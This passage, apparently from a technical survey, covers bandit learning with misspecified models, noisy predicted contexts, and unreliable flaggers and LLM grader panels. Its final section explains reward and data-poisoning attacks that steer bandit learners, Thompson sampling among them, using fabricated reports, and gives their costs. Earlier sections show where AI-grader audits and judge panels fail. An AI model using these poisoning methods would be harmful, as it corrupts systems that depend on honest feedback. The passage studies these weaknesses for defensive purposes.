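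In the self-confirming case, a learner that settles on A loses 0.03 hits per round. It also still estimates B's rate at 5% when the true rate is 12%, so an agency with a 10% threshold would never issue a warning for B. The results from A keep confirming model 1, which is nearly right about A but badly wrong about B.

Forcing the learner to visit B occasionally would not necessarily help, because with these rates the evidence would turn against model 1 only if more than 27% of all inspections went to B. A learner that kept a separate beta posterior for each site would need far fewer visits to show that B's rate is well above 5%. The main fault is in the two models, which tie a high rate at one site to a low rate at the other.

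In the self-defeating case, each inspection tends to lower the probability of the model that led to it. The learner keeps switching between sites, and in the long run A receives about 28% of inspections. The estimates swing between 5% and 10% as the probabilities of the models change. With a warning threshold of 7.5%, one of the two sites would be under a warning at almost any time, however much data the learner collected, even though both true rates are constant and below the threshold.

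Dai and colleagues list the long-run regret under uniform dominance as zero, but this holds only if the better-fitting model also recommends the better arm. Suppose model 1 puts the hit rates at 30% for site A and 5% for site B, model 2 puts them at 5% and 10%, and the true rates are 12% and 9%. Model 2 fits better at both sites, so the learner settles on B and loses an average of 0.03 hits per round.

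Dai and colleagues illustrate the patterns with a firm that sets prices while it learns about demand. The firm is unsure how large demand is and wrong about how strongly customers react to price. If it overestimates their reaction, it eventually settles on one price, which may be the wrong one. If it underestimates their reaction, it may switch between a high and a low price for ever. At the high price, it sells less than both of its models predict, which favours the model under which the low price is better. At the low price, it sells more than both predict, which favours the model under which the high price is better.

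With more models, the learner usually discards most of them. If the average changes in the log-odds have random, symmetric directions, the chance that they can balance with all m models still in use is 2^(1−m), or one in two for two models and about one in 500 for ten. But a few surviving models can still alternate indefinitely. For more than two models, Dai and colleagues give sufficient conditions for each outcome but no complete classification, and their results cover only finite lists of models.

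A separate beta posterior for each site avoids these problems as long as hit rates are constant, results are independent and reports are complete, because the model allows every combination of rates. Changing rates and under-reporting violate these conditions, so the learner's model can still be misspecified.

### Low average regret with rare large losses

Even with a correct model, an algorithm with low average regret can occasionally lose a great deal. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) study "optimized" algorithms, whose average regret grows at the lowest possible rate, proportional to ln T. These include standard Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a version of UCB that fits its allowance for uncertainty to the type of reward. The simpler UCB formula given earlier is not optimized for yes/no findings because its allowance is larger than necessary.

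For many continuous rewards, including normally distributed ones, Fan and Glynn prove that the chance of a regret above x is roughly

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for large values of x up to a fixed fraction of T. The relation gives only the order of magnitude. A loss ten times as large is about ten times as rare, so very large losses contribute as much to the average as moderate ones.

For two arms with normal rewards of variance 1 and means that differ by 0.5, Fan and Glynn's formulas give a typical regret of about 37 over 10,000 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 17. The chance of regret above 1,000 is on the order of one in a thousand, whereas it would be practically zero if regret followed a normal distribution. The maximum possible regret is 5,000. An agency that runs hundreds of learners will probably see such a failure, though it may never see one if it runs only one learner.

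These losses usually begin when the best arm gives unusually poor results in its first few trials. The learner then rates it below another arm and rarely tries it again, so the mistake can last for most of the horizon. About ln T poor results are enough, and the probability of such a run falls only as a power of T. The opposite mistake, overrating a bad arm for most of the horizon, is far less likely because the learner keeps collecting results from that arm.

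Fan and Glynn also prove that when regret is large, the estimates for the inferior arms are still accurate. Checking the learner's predictions at the sites it visits most would therefore not reveal the problem, because the error is at the highest-risk site, which the learner has stopped visiting.

### Smaller tails for yes/no findings

Large losses are less likely when the feedback consists of hits and misses. Suppose site A has a true rate of 10% and site B 5%. KL-UCB abandons A for most of T rounds only if A produces a run of misses long enough to make even a 5% rate implausible. This takes n misses, where 0.95ⁿ is about 1/T. A 10% site produces such a run with probability 0.9ⁿ, or about T^(−2.05), which is less than one in a million for 1,000 rounds.

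If the rates are 5% and 4%, the exponent is −1.26 and the chance is about one in 6,000, ignoring constant factors. The mistake then loses fewer hits per round because the sites are so similar. Fan and Glynn prove that these exponents are exact for KL-UCB and that the tails of other optimised algorithms, including Thompson sampling, can't be lighter than these exponents imply. A learner that looks for rare hits is therefore less exposed than one that compares continuous measurements such as pollutant concentrations.

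### Underestimating the noise

A wrong assumption about noise makes large losses more likely. Fan and Glynn consider KL-UCB for normal rewards when the variance of the best arm is higher than the algorithm assumes. Average regret then grows as a power of T, at least as fast as Tʳ, instead of in proportion to ln T. Their argument about unlucky early results gives

r = 1 − (assumed variance) / (actual variance)

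If the actual variance is twice the assumed variance, regret grows at least like √T. If it is ten times the assumed variance, regret grows at least like T^0.9, which is close to losing a fixed amount in every round.

Fan and Glynn's claim that even the slightest misspecification is harmful applies to very long horizons. If the actual variance is 10% above the assumed one, r is about 0.09. Ignoring constants, T^0.09 exceeds ln T only after more than 10¹⁷ rounds. An inspection agency therefore needn't worry about underestimating the variance by a tenth, but it should worry about underestimating it by half.

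Correlated results have a similar effect. If several inspections at a site take place in the same week under the same temporary conditions, a run of misleading results is more likely than the learner's model implies. The agency may then abandon the site because of a single piece of bad luck.

### The cost of protection against large losses

The remedy is to explore more. Fan and Glynn prove that if a UCB algorithm explores 1 + b times as much, the chance of a regret above x falls from about 1/x to about 1/x^(1+b) or less. This means multiplying the logarithm under the square root in the UCB formula by 1 + b.

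With b = 1, the chance of a regret above 1,000 in the earlier example falls from about one in a thousand to about one in a million, but typical regret doubles from 37 to about 74. The extra exploration also protects against underestimated noise, since doubling the logarithm has the same effect as doubling the assumed variance. This trade-off is probably worthwhile for a warning system, because the extra visits also improve the estimates for low-ranking sites. Fan and Glynn prove the trade-off only for UCB algorithms, so an agency that uses Thompson sampling would have to check by simulation how much wider its posteriors need to be.

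### Choosing on the basis of noisy predictions

Unlike the learners described so far, a contextual bandit observes a context, such as the weather or a patient's condition, before each choice and uses it to predict the reward of each action. Often the true context is hidden and the learner has only another model's prediction of it. In one stop-smoking study, software used data from wearable sensors to estimate every minute whether a participant was stressed.

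Guo, Xu and Murphy (2024), in *Online Learning in Bandits with Predicted Context*, show why ordinary contextual bandits can fail when the context is observed with error. They assume that the reward of action a is a linear function of the true context x, but the learner observes x̃ = x + ε, where the error ε has mean zero. Thompson sampling and UCB normally estimate this function by regression, treating x̃ as the true context. The errors make the relation between context and reward appear weaker than it is, an effect statisticians call attenuation.

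Suppose a hidden contamination score x is 0 or 3 with equal probability, and the prediction x̃ is either 0.9 too high or 0.9 too low. A full inspection is worth x, and a routine check elsewhere is always worth 2. The prediction is accurate enough to show which option is better every time, because x̃ is above 2 exactly when x is 3.

But a regression on rounds with randomly chosen actions gives the wrong rule. The variance of x is 2.25 and the variance of the error is 0.81, so the estimated slope is 2.25/(2.25 + 0.81) = 0.74 instead of 1. When x̃ is 2.1, the regression predicts a value of 1.94 for the full inspection. A learner using this line would choose the routine check and lose 1 unit of reward. This would happen in a quarter of all rounds.

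Statisticians usually correct attenuation by subtracting the known error variance. In the example, this gives the correct slope, 2.25/(3.06 − 0.81) = 1. But the correction fails once the learner uses x̃ to choose its actions. If it made full inspections only when x̃ was 3.9, every inspected case would have an error of +0.9. The errors in these rounds would average 0.9 instead of zero and have no variance, so subtracting 0.81 would introduce a new mistake.

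Guo and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called MEB (Measurement Error Bandit), which combines the correction with inverse propensity weighting. For a context that consists of a single number and a relation through the origin, the estimated slope for action a is

θ̂ₐ = Σ wₜx̃ₜrₜ / (Σ wₜx̃ₜ² − Tσ²)

where σ² is the error variance, T is the number of rounds so far, and wₜ is the inverse propensity weight for round t, or 0 if the learner chose the other action. The weights make the chosen rounds representative of all rounds, so that subtracting the error variance works again.

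After a warm-up period, each round has three steps:

1. Estimate the relation between context and reward for each action with the weighted formula.
2. Find the action with the higher predicted reward for the current x̃.
3. Choose that action with high probability and the other with a small probability p₀.

The algorithm therefore does not use Thompson sampling. In the standard version, p₀ falls as t^(−1/3), from 10% in round 1,000 to 1% in round one million, and total regret grows no faster than about T^(2/3). If p₀ stays fixed, regret relative to a benchmark that must also explore with probability p₀ grows at about √T.

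These guarantees require prediction errors that average zero, have a variance that is known or can be estimated well, and are too small to change which action is best. If the errors are large enough to change the best action, a fixed loss per round may be unavoidable. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the true context is 0.2 or −0.2, and the prediction has the correct sign only 60% of the time. Even a learner that knew the exact relation between context and reward would choose the wrong action in 40% of rounds and lose 0.16 per round on average. Guo and colleagues leave open what happens when predictions are systematically too high or too low, as they would be if the prediction model had learned from incomplete records.

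They tested MEB on artificial data over 50,000 rounds and, over 2,500 rounds, on a simulation based on HeartSteps, a trial of a phone app that suggests physical activity. The table gives the average regret per round over 100 runs. "MEB without weights" subtracts the error variance but does not correct for the learner's choices. The reward noise had a variance of 0.1 in the artificial cases shown and 5.0 in the HeartSteps cases, which matches the real trial.

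| Simulation | Variance of context error | Thompson sampling | UCB | MEB | MEB without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.039 |
| Artificial | 1.0 | 0.769 | 0.721 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| Artificial | 2.0 | 1.195 | 1.333 | 0.368 | 0.584 |
| HeartSteps | 0.1 | 1.030 | 0.743 | 0.831 | 1.173 |
| HeartSteps | 1.0 | 1.321 | 0.918 | 1.458 | 1.322 |
| HeartSteps | 2.0 | 1.585 | 2.415 | 1.577 | 1.436 |

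On the artificial data, MEB reduced the regret of Thompson sampling by 45% to 73%. It also did much better than Thompson sampling in HeartSteps simulations with little reward noise and larger context errors, but at the realistic noise level it was not the best method in any of the three cases. Guo and colleagues attribute UCB's two wins to negligible context errors, which does not fit the second win, where the error variance was 1.0. More likely, 2,500 very noisy results were too few, and the noise added by weighting outweighed the reduction in bias.

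## User flags and automatic graders of unknown reliability

MEB can correct for noisy predictions only because their noise level is known. A learner that relies on public reports or AI verdicts usually lacks this information. It has to work out which sources are reliable, and this requires some trustworthy results for comparison. Experts can supply these, but only for a small share of cases.

### How DETECTIVE learns whom to believe

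Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals*, study this problem for a social network whose users can flag news items as fake. Experts can check only a few items a day, and the network removes those they find fake. A learner called DETECTIVE uses the flags to choose which items to send to the experts, and uses the experts' findings to learn how accurate each user is.

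In the model, user u flags a fake item with probability hᵤ and a genuine item with probability fᵤ. If ω is the share of items that are fake and users act independently, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an item is fake:

ω/(1−ω) × ∏ hᵤ/fᵤ × ∏ (1−hᵤ)/(1−fᵤ)

The first product covers users who flagged the item, and the second covers users who saw it but did not flag it. Many users never flag anything. If a user reviews only a tenth of the items they see, hᵤ and fᵤ both fall by a factor of ten. The ratio hᵤ/fᵤ stays the same, so a flag counts as much as before, but the absence of a flag means very little.

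Each day has four steps:

1. For every user, draw one plausible value of each rate from the current posterior.
2. Use these values to calculate the probability that each unchecked item is fake.
3. Multiply this probability by the number of people who would still see the item if it stayed up, and send the k items with the highest results to the experts.
4. Remove the fakes and update the posteriors of the users who saw the checked items.

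With beta priors, the update uses the same counting rule as for inspection sites. If experts find that an item is fake, each user who saw it gets one more success or failure in the record for hᵤ.

The random draws lead the learner to test users it has little data on. Tschiatschek and colleagues argue that a learner with a single best estimate for each user can keep losing the same amount every round. In their example, one user is right slightly more than half the time, and another is either always right or always wrong. A learner that keeps following the first user never learns which is true of the second. The example presumably requires the two users to see different items, because an expert check of one item both had seen would show whether the second user is right or wrong.

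For a simplified version of the problem, DETECTIVE's regret over T rounds provably grows roughly like √T, so its regret per round falls towards zero. But the bound also depends on the number of possible selections, which is 53,130 when the learner picks 5 of 25 items, so it is too loose to show how well the method works over a few hundred rounds.

### Tests with hostile users

The experiments simulated news spreading among 4,039 Facebook users with 88,234 connections. In each of 100 rounds, 25 users each posted an item, about 20% of items were fake, and experts could check five. Good users labelled 90% of items correctly, hostile users 10% and indifferent users 50%. Tschiatschek and colleagues averaged the results over only five runs and presented them as charts.

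With equal numbers of the three types of user, DETECTIVE's performance converged to that of a method that knew every user's accuracy from the start. In another test, with only good and hostile users, DETECTIVE remained effective even when most users were hostile. A rule that assumed everyone was right 60% of the time got worse as the share of hostile users rose.

For example, suppose three good and seven hostile users see an item, and each acts as is typical for their type. If the item is fake, only the three good users flag it. The fixed rule multiplies the odds that an item is fake by 1.5 for each flag and divides them by 1.5 for each user who doesn't flag it, so it gives this item a 5% chance of being fake. If the item is genuine, the seven hostile users flag it, and the rule gives it a 56% chance of being fake. The rule would therefore send the wrong item to the experts. A learner given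 the users' types would assign the right answer a probability close to 100% in both cases, because someone who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 90% of the time.

The hostile users in this test were therefore an easy kind to deal with. A user who flags at random provides no information, and one who flags honestly until it matters can do damage. Suppose an account correctly flags 45 of the first 50 fake items that experts check. With a Beta(1,1) prior, its estimated hᵤ is 46/52, or 88%. If the account then stops flagging fakes, experts have to check 40 more fake items before the estimate falls to 50%. Discounting old results would shorten this delay, as it does when the risk at a site changes.

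DETECTIVE's choice of items can also distort its estimates. It learns a user's flagging rates only from items that experts have checked, and flags influence which items they check. If experts checked only items that a particular user had flagged, that user would appear to flag 100% of both fake and genuine items, and the flags would seem worthless. Random checks of other items, combined with inverse propensity weighting, would prevent this.

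### When three flags count as one

DETECTIVE's formula also assumes that users act independently, and this assumption can matter more than their accuracy. Suppose each user flags 80% of bad items and 10% of good ones, and 1% of items are bad, so the initial odds that an item is bad are 1 to 99. One flag multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8, which gives a probability of 8/107, or 7.5%. Three independent flags multiply them by 8³ = 512, which gives 84%.

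If one person controls all three accounts, the second and third flags add no evidence and the probability stays at 7.5%. An agency with a 10% warning threshold should not issue a warning in that case, but should if the flags are independent.

Even a slight suspicion makes a large difference. Let c be the chance that the three flags on an item come from a single source. They then multiply the odds by

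[0.8c + 0.512(1 − c)] / [0.1c + 0.001(1 − c)]

| Chance of a single source | Probability that the item is bad |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84% |
| 1% | 72% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 39% | 14% |
| 100% | 7.5% |

The probability falls so quickly because a single source puts three flags on 10% of good items, whereas three independent flaggers do so on only 0.1%.

The problem would show up in how often all three accounts flag the same item. Three independent flaggers would all flag a given item about 0.6% of the time, while three copies would do so 10.7% of the time. Tracking each account's accuracy separately would not reveal the problem, since each one marks 80% of bad items and 10% of good ones.

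A few expert checks would also help show whether the flaggers are independent or copies. Among items with all three flags, 84% are bad if the flaggers are independent and 7.5% if they are copies. Suppose the agency at first considers both explanations equally likely, and experts check three such items at random and find them all good. The probability that the accounts are copies then rises to 99.5%. Fabricated records are harder to expose if the attacker uses the accounts together only once, on the item that matters.

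### Panels of AI graders

Developers often use large language models (LLMs) to grade the output of other AI systems, because human graders cannot keep up with the volume. They may combine the votes of several models from different companies in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority answer of 100 people.

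The effective number of independent votes among k graders is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the nine models ρ was 0.39, so the panel was worth only 2.2 independent votes. With this correlation, no number of additional models could bring the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. In the three-flag example, a 39% chance of a single source also produces a correlation of 0.39, and the probability that the item is bad is then 14% instead of 84%.

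All nine models gave the same answer for 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of these, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. Across all 1,000 items, the panel was right on 72.0% and the best single model on 71.8%. Weighted voting and other ways of combining the answers closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even when these methods had access to the correct answers.

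Some of these errors may be defensible answers to questions on which people disagreed. But the panel was still worth only 2.5 votes on an easier task, where it was right 88.7% of the time. Other tests gave similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten models at about 3.5 votes, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) puts 32 models at about two when it counts each answer simply as right or wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate shared errors. A developer with a panel of five models would therefore probably gain more from a few human checks than from a sixth model.

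### Spending a small test budget on severe failures

Some tests need no grader, because a program can compare the outcome with a known correct result. The main constraint is then how many tests a developer can run. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) uses Thompson sampling to decide which tests to run and repeat.

They tested an AI agent that handles airline customers' requests, with another AI system playing the customer. The arms are 70 scenarios, such as changing a flight or cancelling a booking. Because the agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next, the learner keeps a beta posterior for each scenario's failure rate. It also gives each scenario a fixed severity score:

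- 5 if the task involves an irreversible action;
- 4 if it changes a booking and requires payment or confirmation;
- 3 if it changes a booking without either;
- 1 if it only looks up information.

In each round, the learner draws a failure rate for every scenario, multiplies it by the severity score and runs the scenario with the highest result. Suppose an irreversible cancellation has failed once in ten runs and a lookup seven times in ten. With Beta(1,1) priors, the mean failure rates are 17% and 67%. Multiplying them by severity scores of 5 and 1 gives 0.83 and 0.67, so the learner would usually run the cancellation.

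A second version also predicts a scenario's failure rate from its features, such as whether it involves a payment. The prediction counts as much as two tests in the posterior. If the predicted failure rate is 80% for a scenario nobody has run, the scenario starts at Beta(2.6, 1.4) instead of Beta(1,1).

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compared the methods by replaying 824 recorded tests in 30 random orders. For each method, they added up the severity scores of the failures it found. The table gives these totals as a percentage of the highest possible total for the same number of tests.

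| Method | 50 tests | 300 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equal number of tests per scenario | 24.9% | 37.0% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 70.4% |
| Highest failure rate × severity | 82.1% | 82.5% |
| Thompson sampling × severity | 81.8% | 90.3% |
| Thompson sampling × severity, with predictions | 86.1% | 90.1% |

The second and third methods also picked a scenario at random 10% of the time. With 50 tests, most of the gain came from using earlier results and severity scores, and even the simple third method uses both. Predictions added about four percentage points, and Thompson sampling alone added nothing. Thompson sampling's exploration helped with 300 tests. By 700 tests, all four adaptive methods had found nearly everything, because the replay had almost run out of recorded tests.

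Failures were common in this experiment, so it provides limited evidence about rare disasters. The reported costs and failures per dollar imply that about 43% of tests failed when they were spread evenly across scenarios. If only 1% had failed, 50 such tests would have found an average of 0.5 failures, too few to guide the learner. The score also counts repeated failures in the same scenario, whereas a developer would often prefer to find a new problem. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure.

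A wrong severity score can also make the learner neglect an important scenario, and a scenario with few tests may be dangerous even if it has never failed. In the recordings, 24 scenarios never failed, but some had only six tests. Six successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn developers to treat such scenarios as unexamined rather than safe.

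### Random audits of cheap verdicts

When no program can check the outcome, a developer can rely on an automatic grader and have people audit some of its verdicts. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) shows how to limit the share of errors that escape an audit without assuming anything about how good the grader is.

Each decision comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1, which can be the grader's verdict. The method audits every decision whose score is below a threshold τ and spot-checks the rest with a small probability γ. Whenever an audit finds an error, it adjusts the threshold:

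τ ← τ + η(1 − π − α)/π

Here π is the probability with which the method audited that decision (1 or γ), α is the share of errors that may go unaudited, and η sets the step size. Dividing by π is a form of inverse propensity weighting. With α = 10% and γ = 5%, an error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 17η, because it stands for about twenty such errors. An error found below the threshold lowers it by only 0.1η. A grader that is confident when wrong therefore quickly triggers more audits.

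Gibbs and colleagues prove that after n errors the expected share that went unaudited differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n

A poor grader does not weaken this guarantee, but it does require more audits. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports simulations of a related method based on random human audits. That method also remained valid when the graders were biased, when their errors were strongly correlated, and when all of them failed on the same 8% of cases.

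The guarantee is much weaker when errors are rare. With η = 0.01 and γ = 5%, the bound is 120/n, so it takes 1,200 errors to bring the unaudited share within ten percentage points of the target, or 120,000 decisions if 1% of them are wrong. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose a different measure of error for such cases. An agency looking for rare problems would probably need that measure or much more frequent spot checks.

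### Auditing only the informative cases

Developers also use easily obtained verdicts to choose between versions of an AI system. In *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (Wu, 2026), the learner picks a version, such as a particular prompt, and uses it on a new request. It then receives an easily obtained diagnostic, such as a grader's output or the type of request, and decides whether to ask for an expert audit, up to a total of M audits.

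An audit may help a lot in telling two versions apart on some kinds of request and not at all on others. Suppose requests fall into four equally common groups. In one group, prompt A gives a correct answer 70% of the time and prompt B 30%. In the other three, both are right half the time. Overall, A is right 55% of the time and B 45%, but the learner has no information about which group accounts for the difference.

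The number of audits needed to detect a gap is roughly proportional to 1/gap². A learner that ignores the groups has to detect a gap of 10 percentage points, which takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 units of auditing. A learner that analyses each group separately has to detect a gap of 40 points in one of the four groups. That takes about 1/0.4² ≈ 6 units per group, or 25 in total, which is about a quarter as many audits.

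Wu proves a general version of this result. For one family of problems, the number of audits needed is of the order of

dg/Δ² with reusable groups, and dg²/Δ² without them

where g is the number of groups in an example like this one, Δ is half the gap within the informative group, and d measures how many independent ways the versions can differ. A few audits can therefore be enough when the diagnostic sorts requests into a small number of groups that keep recurring. If the diagnostic almost never puts two requests in the same group, what the learner finds out about one group is of no use later and the advantage disappears. The exact guarantee is much more cautious than these formulas. For the two prompts and 10,000 requests, it requires about 2,400 audits.

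In 36 simulated settings, Wu compared Thompson sampling that used the groups with a version that ignored them. Using the groups reduced regret by 44% with up to 128 audits and by 66% with up to 512. In these simulations, the learner had a correct list of the possible groups and quality differences.

Waiting for informative requests also takes time. In a separate simulation, a method that chose which results to audit took almost five times as many rounds to use up its audits as methods that audited every round. Its regret was about 6% lower than that of Thompson sampling with audits every round, but the difference was unclear in 18 of 24 settings. A warning system would have to weigh any saving in audits against slower detection.

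### When the assumed feedback process is wrong

The learner can fail badly if it is wrong about where audits are informative. Suppose it assumes that the two prompts differ only in group 1 and therefore audits only that group, but they differ only in group 2. No number of audits in group 1 will then show which prompt is better. The learner can make this mistake even if it correctly assumes that one prompt is better by 10 points overall.

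Wu constructs a subtler case in which the difference is spread evenly: the better prompt is right 55% of the time in every group, and the other 45%. The learner's assumed success rates in group 1 are still 70% and 30%. If those rates were correct, choosing by majority after 21 audits there would pick the worse prompt about 3% of the time. At the true rates, it does so 32% of the time. Auditing other groups would not help, because every audit now carries little information. In general, Wu's guarantee no longer holds once the assumed success rates are off by half the gap that the audits have to detect, or 20 points in this example.

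The next table shows how such errors affected Thompson sampling that used groups, compared with the version that ignored the groups. A ratio above 1 means using the groups made the result worse.

| Error in the learner's assumptions | Regret compared with ignoring groups |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Results within groups off by up to 10 points, overall quality correct | 0.88 |
| Results within groups off by up to 20 points, overall quality correct | 1.03 |
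| Difference spread evenly over all groups | 1.07 |
| Overall quality off by up to 5 points | 1.40 |
| Overall quality off by up to 10 points | 1.80 |

Errors about overall quality did the most damage, perhaps because they can change both which version looks best and where the learner expects to find the evidence.

Tests with real graders suggest that such errors are hard to avoid. On JudgeBench, a collection of tasks for testing AI graders, Wu used 144 items with trusted labels to estimate the groups and the quality differences. Two versions of the method then had 12 and 16 times as much regret as Thompson sampling that audited without selecting groups. Choosing the option that had done best on the 144 items produced no regret. On data from the 32 models that Li and colleagues studied, the first version of group selection did no better than auditing all groups. A revised version did better,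 but Wu designed it after seeing why the first had failed, so the improvement still needs an independent test.

### Why summary statistics of grader quality are not enough

Measuring a grader's accuracy in advance is not enough to avoid these problems, because two graders with the same accuracy can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose experts would approve 70% of the answers from version A and 60% of those from version B, and both graders disagree with the experts on 20% of answers from each version. The first grader makes its errors at random, so it approves 62% of A's answers and 56% of B's, which is the right order. The second errs only by rejecting good answers from A and approving bad answers from B, so it approves 50% of A's answers and 80% of B's, which is the wrong order.

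Separate rates of false approvals and false rejections for each version would show the difference. For feedback on a continuous scale, however, Wu proves that no fixed, finite list of statistics is always enough. The proof constructs two feedback processes with the same best options and the same value for every statistic on the list. In one, each audited score rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so ten audits can identify the real situation among 1,024. In the other, the same audits provide no information, and even the best method has at least 25 times as much regret over 1,024 rounds.

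This is a worst case, and real graders probably differ in less contrived ways. The result also does not apply when a few numbers describe the feedback completely, as they do for a single grader that answers yes or no in a fixed set of situations. For panels, the choice of statistic already matters in practice. Li and colleagues found that the same 32 models were equivalent to about two people when answers were scored as right or wrong, between 2.3 and 3.8 when the panel had to reproduce the distribution of human answers, and between 4.2 and 6.5 by a measure of how varied the models' errors were. An agency that wants to base warnings on such a panel should therefore have experts check how often the warnings themselves are right.

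## Experiments in misleading a bandit learner with fake reports

Fan and Glynn showed that a run of bad luck can make a learner neglect the best arm for most of the horizon. An attacker can produce the same effect through reward poisoning, by faking such a run. The learner then rarely collects the findings that would expose the fake results.

### Why a little false data can have a lasting effect

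In the two-site example, inspectors had 2 hits in 20 visits to A and 1 in 20 visits to B. Thompson sampling would send the next team to B with probability 0.30. Suppose someone adds 10 fabricated "nothing found" reports for A. A's posterior moves from Beta(3,19) to Beta(3,29), and the probability that the next team goes to B rises to 0.46. With 30 fabricated reports, it is 0.67.

Ten false reports also lower the estimate for A from 13.6% to 9.4%, and 30 lower it to 5.8%. With a 10% warning threshold, 10 reports are enough to cancel the warning at A, even though A still ranks slightly above B.

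Real inspections can correct the estimate, but the false reports have made the learner less likely to inspect A. If A's true hit rate is 15%, the expected estimate passes 10% again only after 44 more inspections of A following the 30 false reports. If the learner visits A once every three rounds, that takes about 130 rounds.

The effect becomes much stronger as false reports accumulate. The table assumes that the learner already knows B's hit rate to be 5%.

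| Fabricated misses at A | Estimate for A | Chance that the next team goes to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6% | 92% |
| 30 | 5.8% | 53% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| 200 | 1.4% | 0.1% |

After 200 false reports, the learner would at first visit A only about once in 1,000 rounds, however high the true rate there was.

### Altering reports on their way to the learner

In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) showed that an attacker can mislead a bandit learner with little effort. They attacked UCB and epsilon-greedy, which is the greedy rule with occasional random picks. In their simulations, these picks became rarer over time.

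The attacker sees which arm the learner chose and the true reward, and can change that reward by any amount before the learner receives it. It knows which algorithm the learner uses and how noisy the rewards are, but not the arms' true averages. It wants the learner to choose one particular arm, the target, in almost every round. The size of the attack is the total amount of change over all rounds, and researchers call the upper limit on this total the attacker's corruption budget, C.

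The attacker leaves the target's rewards alone and lowers those of the other arms until the target looks best. A good learner rarely chooses arms that look inferior, so the attacker rarely has to pay. If the learner's regret grows as log T, it chooses those arms only about log T times. Up to constants and slower-growing factors, the costs are

(Σᵢ Δᵢ) log T + σK √(log T) for epsilon-greedy, and (Σᵢ Δᵢ) log T + σK log T for UCB,

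where Δᵢ is the amount by which arm i's true average exceeds the target's, σ is the noise level and K is the number of arms. Going from 10,000 rounds to 10 million raises log T by only 75%. Raising the target's rewards instead would cost an amount proportional to T, because the attacker would have to pay in nearly every round.

In simulations with two arms, epsilon-greedy chose the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, and in 6 without an attack. UCB chose the worse arm in all but two of 10 million rounds under attack, and in 156 without one. Most of the total change to UCB's rewards came near the start, in large changes that lowered the better arm's average so far that UCB did not choose it again for a very long time. This was possible because the simulated rewards had no lower limit. A field report cannot be worse than "nothing found", so these figures do not apply to yes/no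 inspections.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) describes an attacker that does not need to know which algorithm the learner uses. It has the same access to every reward. It uses the true rewards to estimate how far each arm could be above the target arm, and lowers that arm's rewards accordingly. The total change it makes to the rewards still grows only as log T against any learner whose regret grows as log T.

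The experiments tested the attack on UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, with two arms over 100,000 rounds. The attack made all three choose the worse arm most of the time. Thompson sampling took less manipulation to mislead than UCB because it settled faster on the arm that looked best. UCB kept returning to the other arm, and the attacker had to manipulate the feedback each time.

Liu and Shroff conclude that no good bandit algorithm can withstand an attack on its rewards if the attacker sees each choice before acting and can change the rewards without limit. They acknowledge that robust algorithms exist for attackers who must act before the learner chooses.

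### Altering stored data

Many systems store feedback and update the learner in batches, for example once a night. An attacker then needs access only to the stored data. Ma, Jun and colleagues showed in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (2018) that slight changes to stored rewards can make a contextual bandit choose the arm an attacker wants in a context the attacker has picked.

Liu and Shroff extended this to learners without contexts. Here the attacker must know the algorithm. The attacker looks for the smallest changes to the stored rewards, measured by the sum of their squares, that make the learner choose the target arm next with high probability. In 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 stored rewards, the attack always succeeded, although the target was the worst arm. The changes amounted to less than 10% of the overall size of the rewards for epsilon-greedy, less than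 5% for Thompson sampling and less than 2% for UCB. UCB probably needed the smallest changes because it already adds a large bonus to the estimated reward of an arm it has rarely tried.

The 5% is probably too low for standard Thompson sampling. The version Liu and Shroff describe divides each arm's average by the noise variance before making its random draws. At their noise level, this magnifies the differences between arms a hundredfold, so the draws have little effect and the learner is almost greedy. The attack also controls choices only until the next update, and Liu and Shroff did not test how long the effect lasts once new genuine data arrive.

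### Learners designed for hostile rewards

Adversarial bandit algorithms might seem to protect against fake reports, because they do not assume that each arm has a fixed average reward and they guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, for any sequence of rewards. Exp3, a well-known example, picks arms at random but favours those that have done well.

Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, showed that this guarantee does not protect the learner, because it applies to the rewards the learner receives, including false ones. They use losses between 0 and 1, where lower is better. Suppose the target arm's loss is always 0.5 and the other arm's is always 0. Whenever the learner chooses the other arm, the attacker changes the reported loss to 1. In the falsified records, the target arm is better by 0.5 in every round, so a learner with low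 regret has to choose it nearly all the time. Regret calculated from those records would be low, but the learner actually loses 0.5 in almost every round.

This attacker also sees every choice and loss, but it can report only valid values. It does not need to know the algorithm, only how fast the algorithm's regret grows. If regret grows as T^α and the target's loss is always at least ρ below the maximum, the expected cost is at most

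M T^α / ρ

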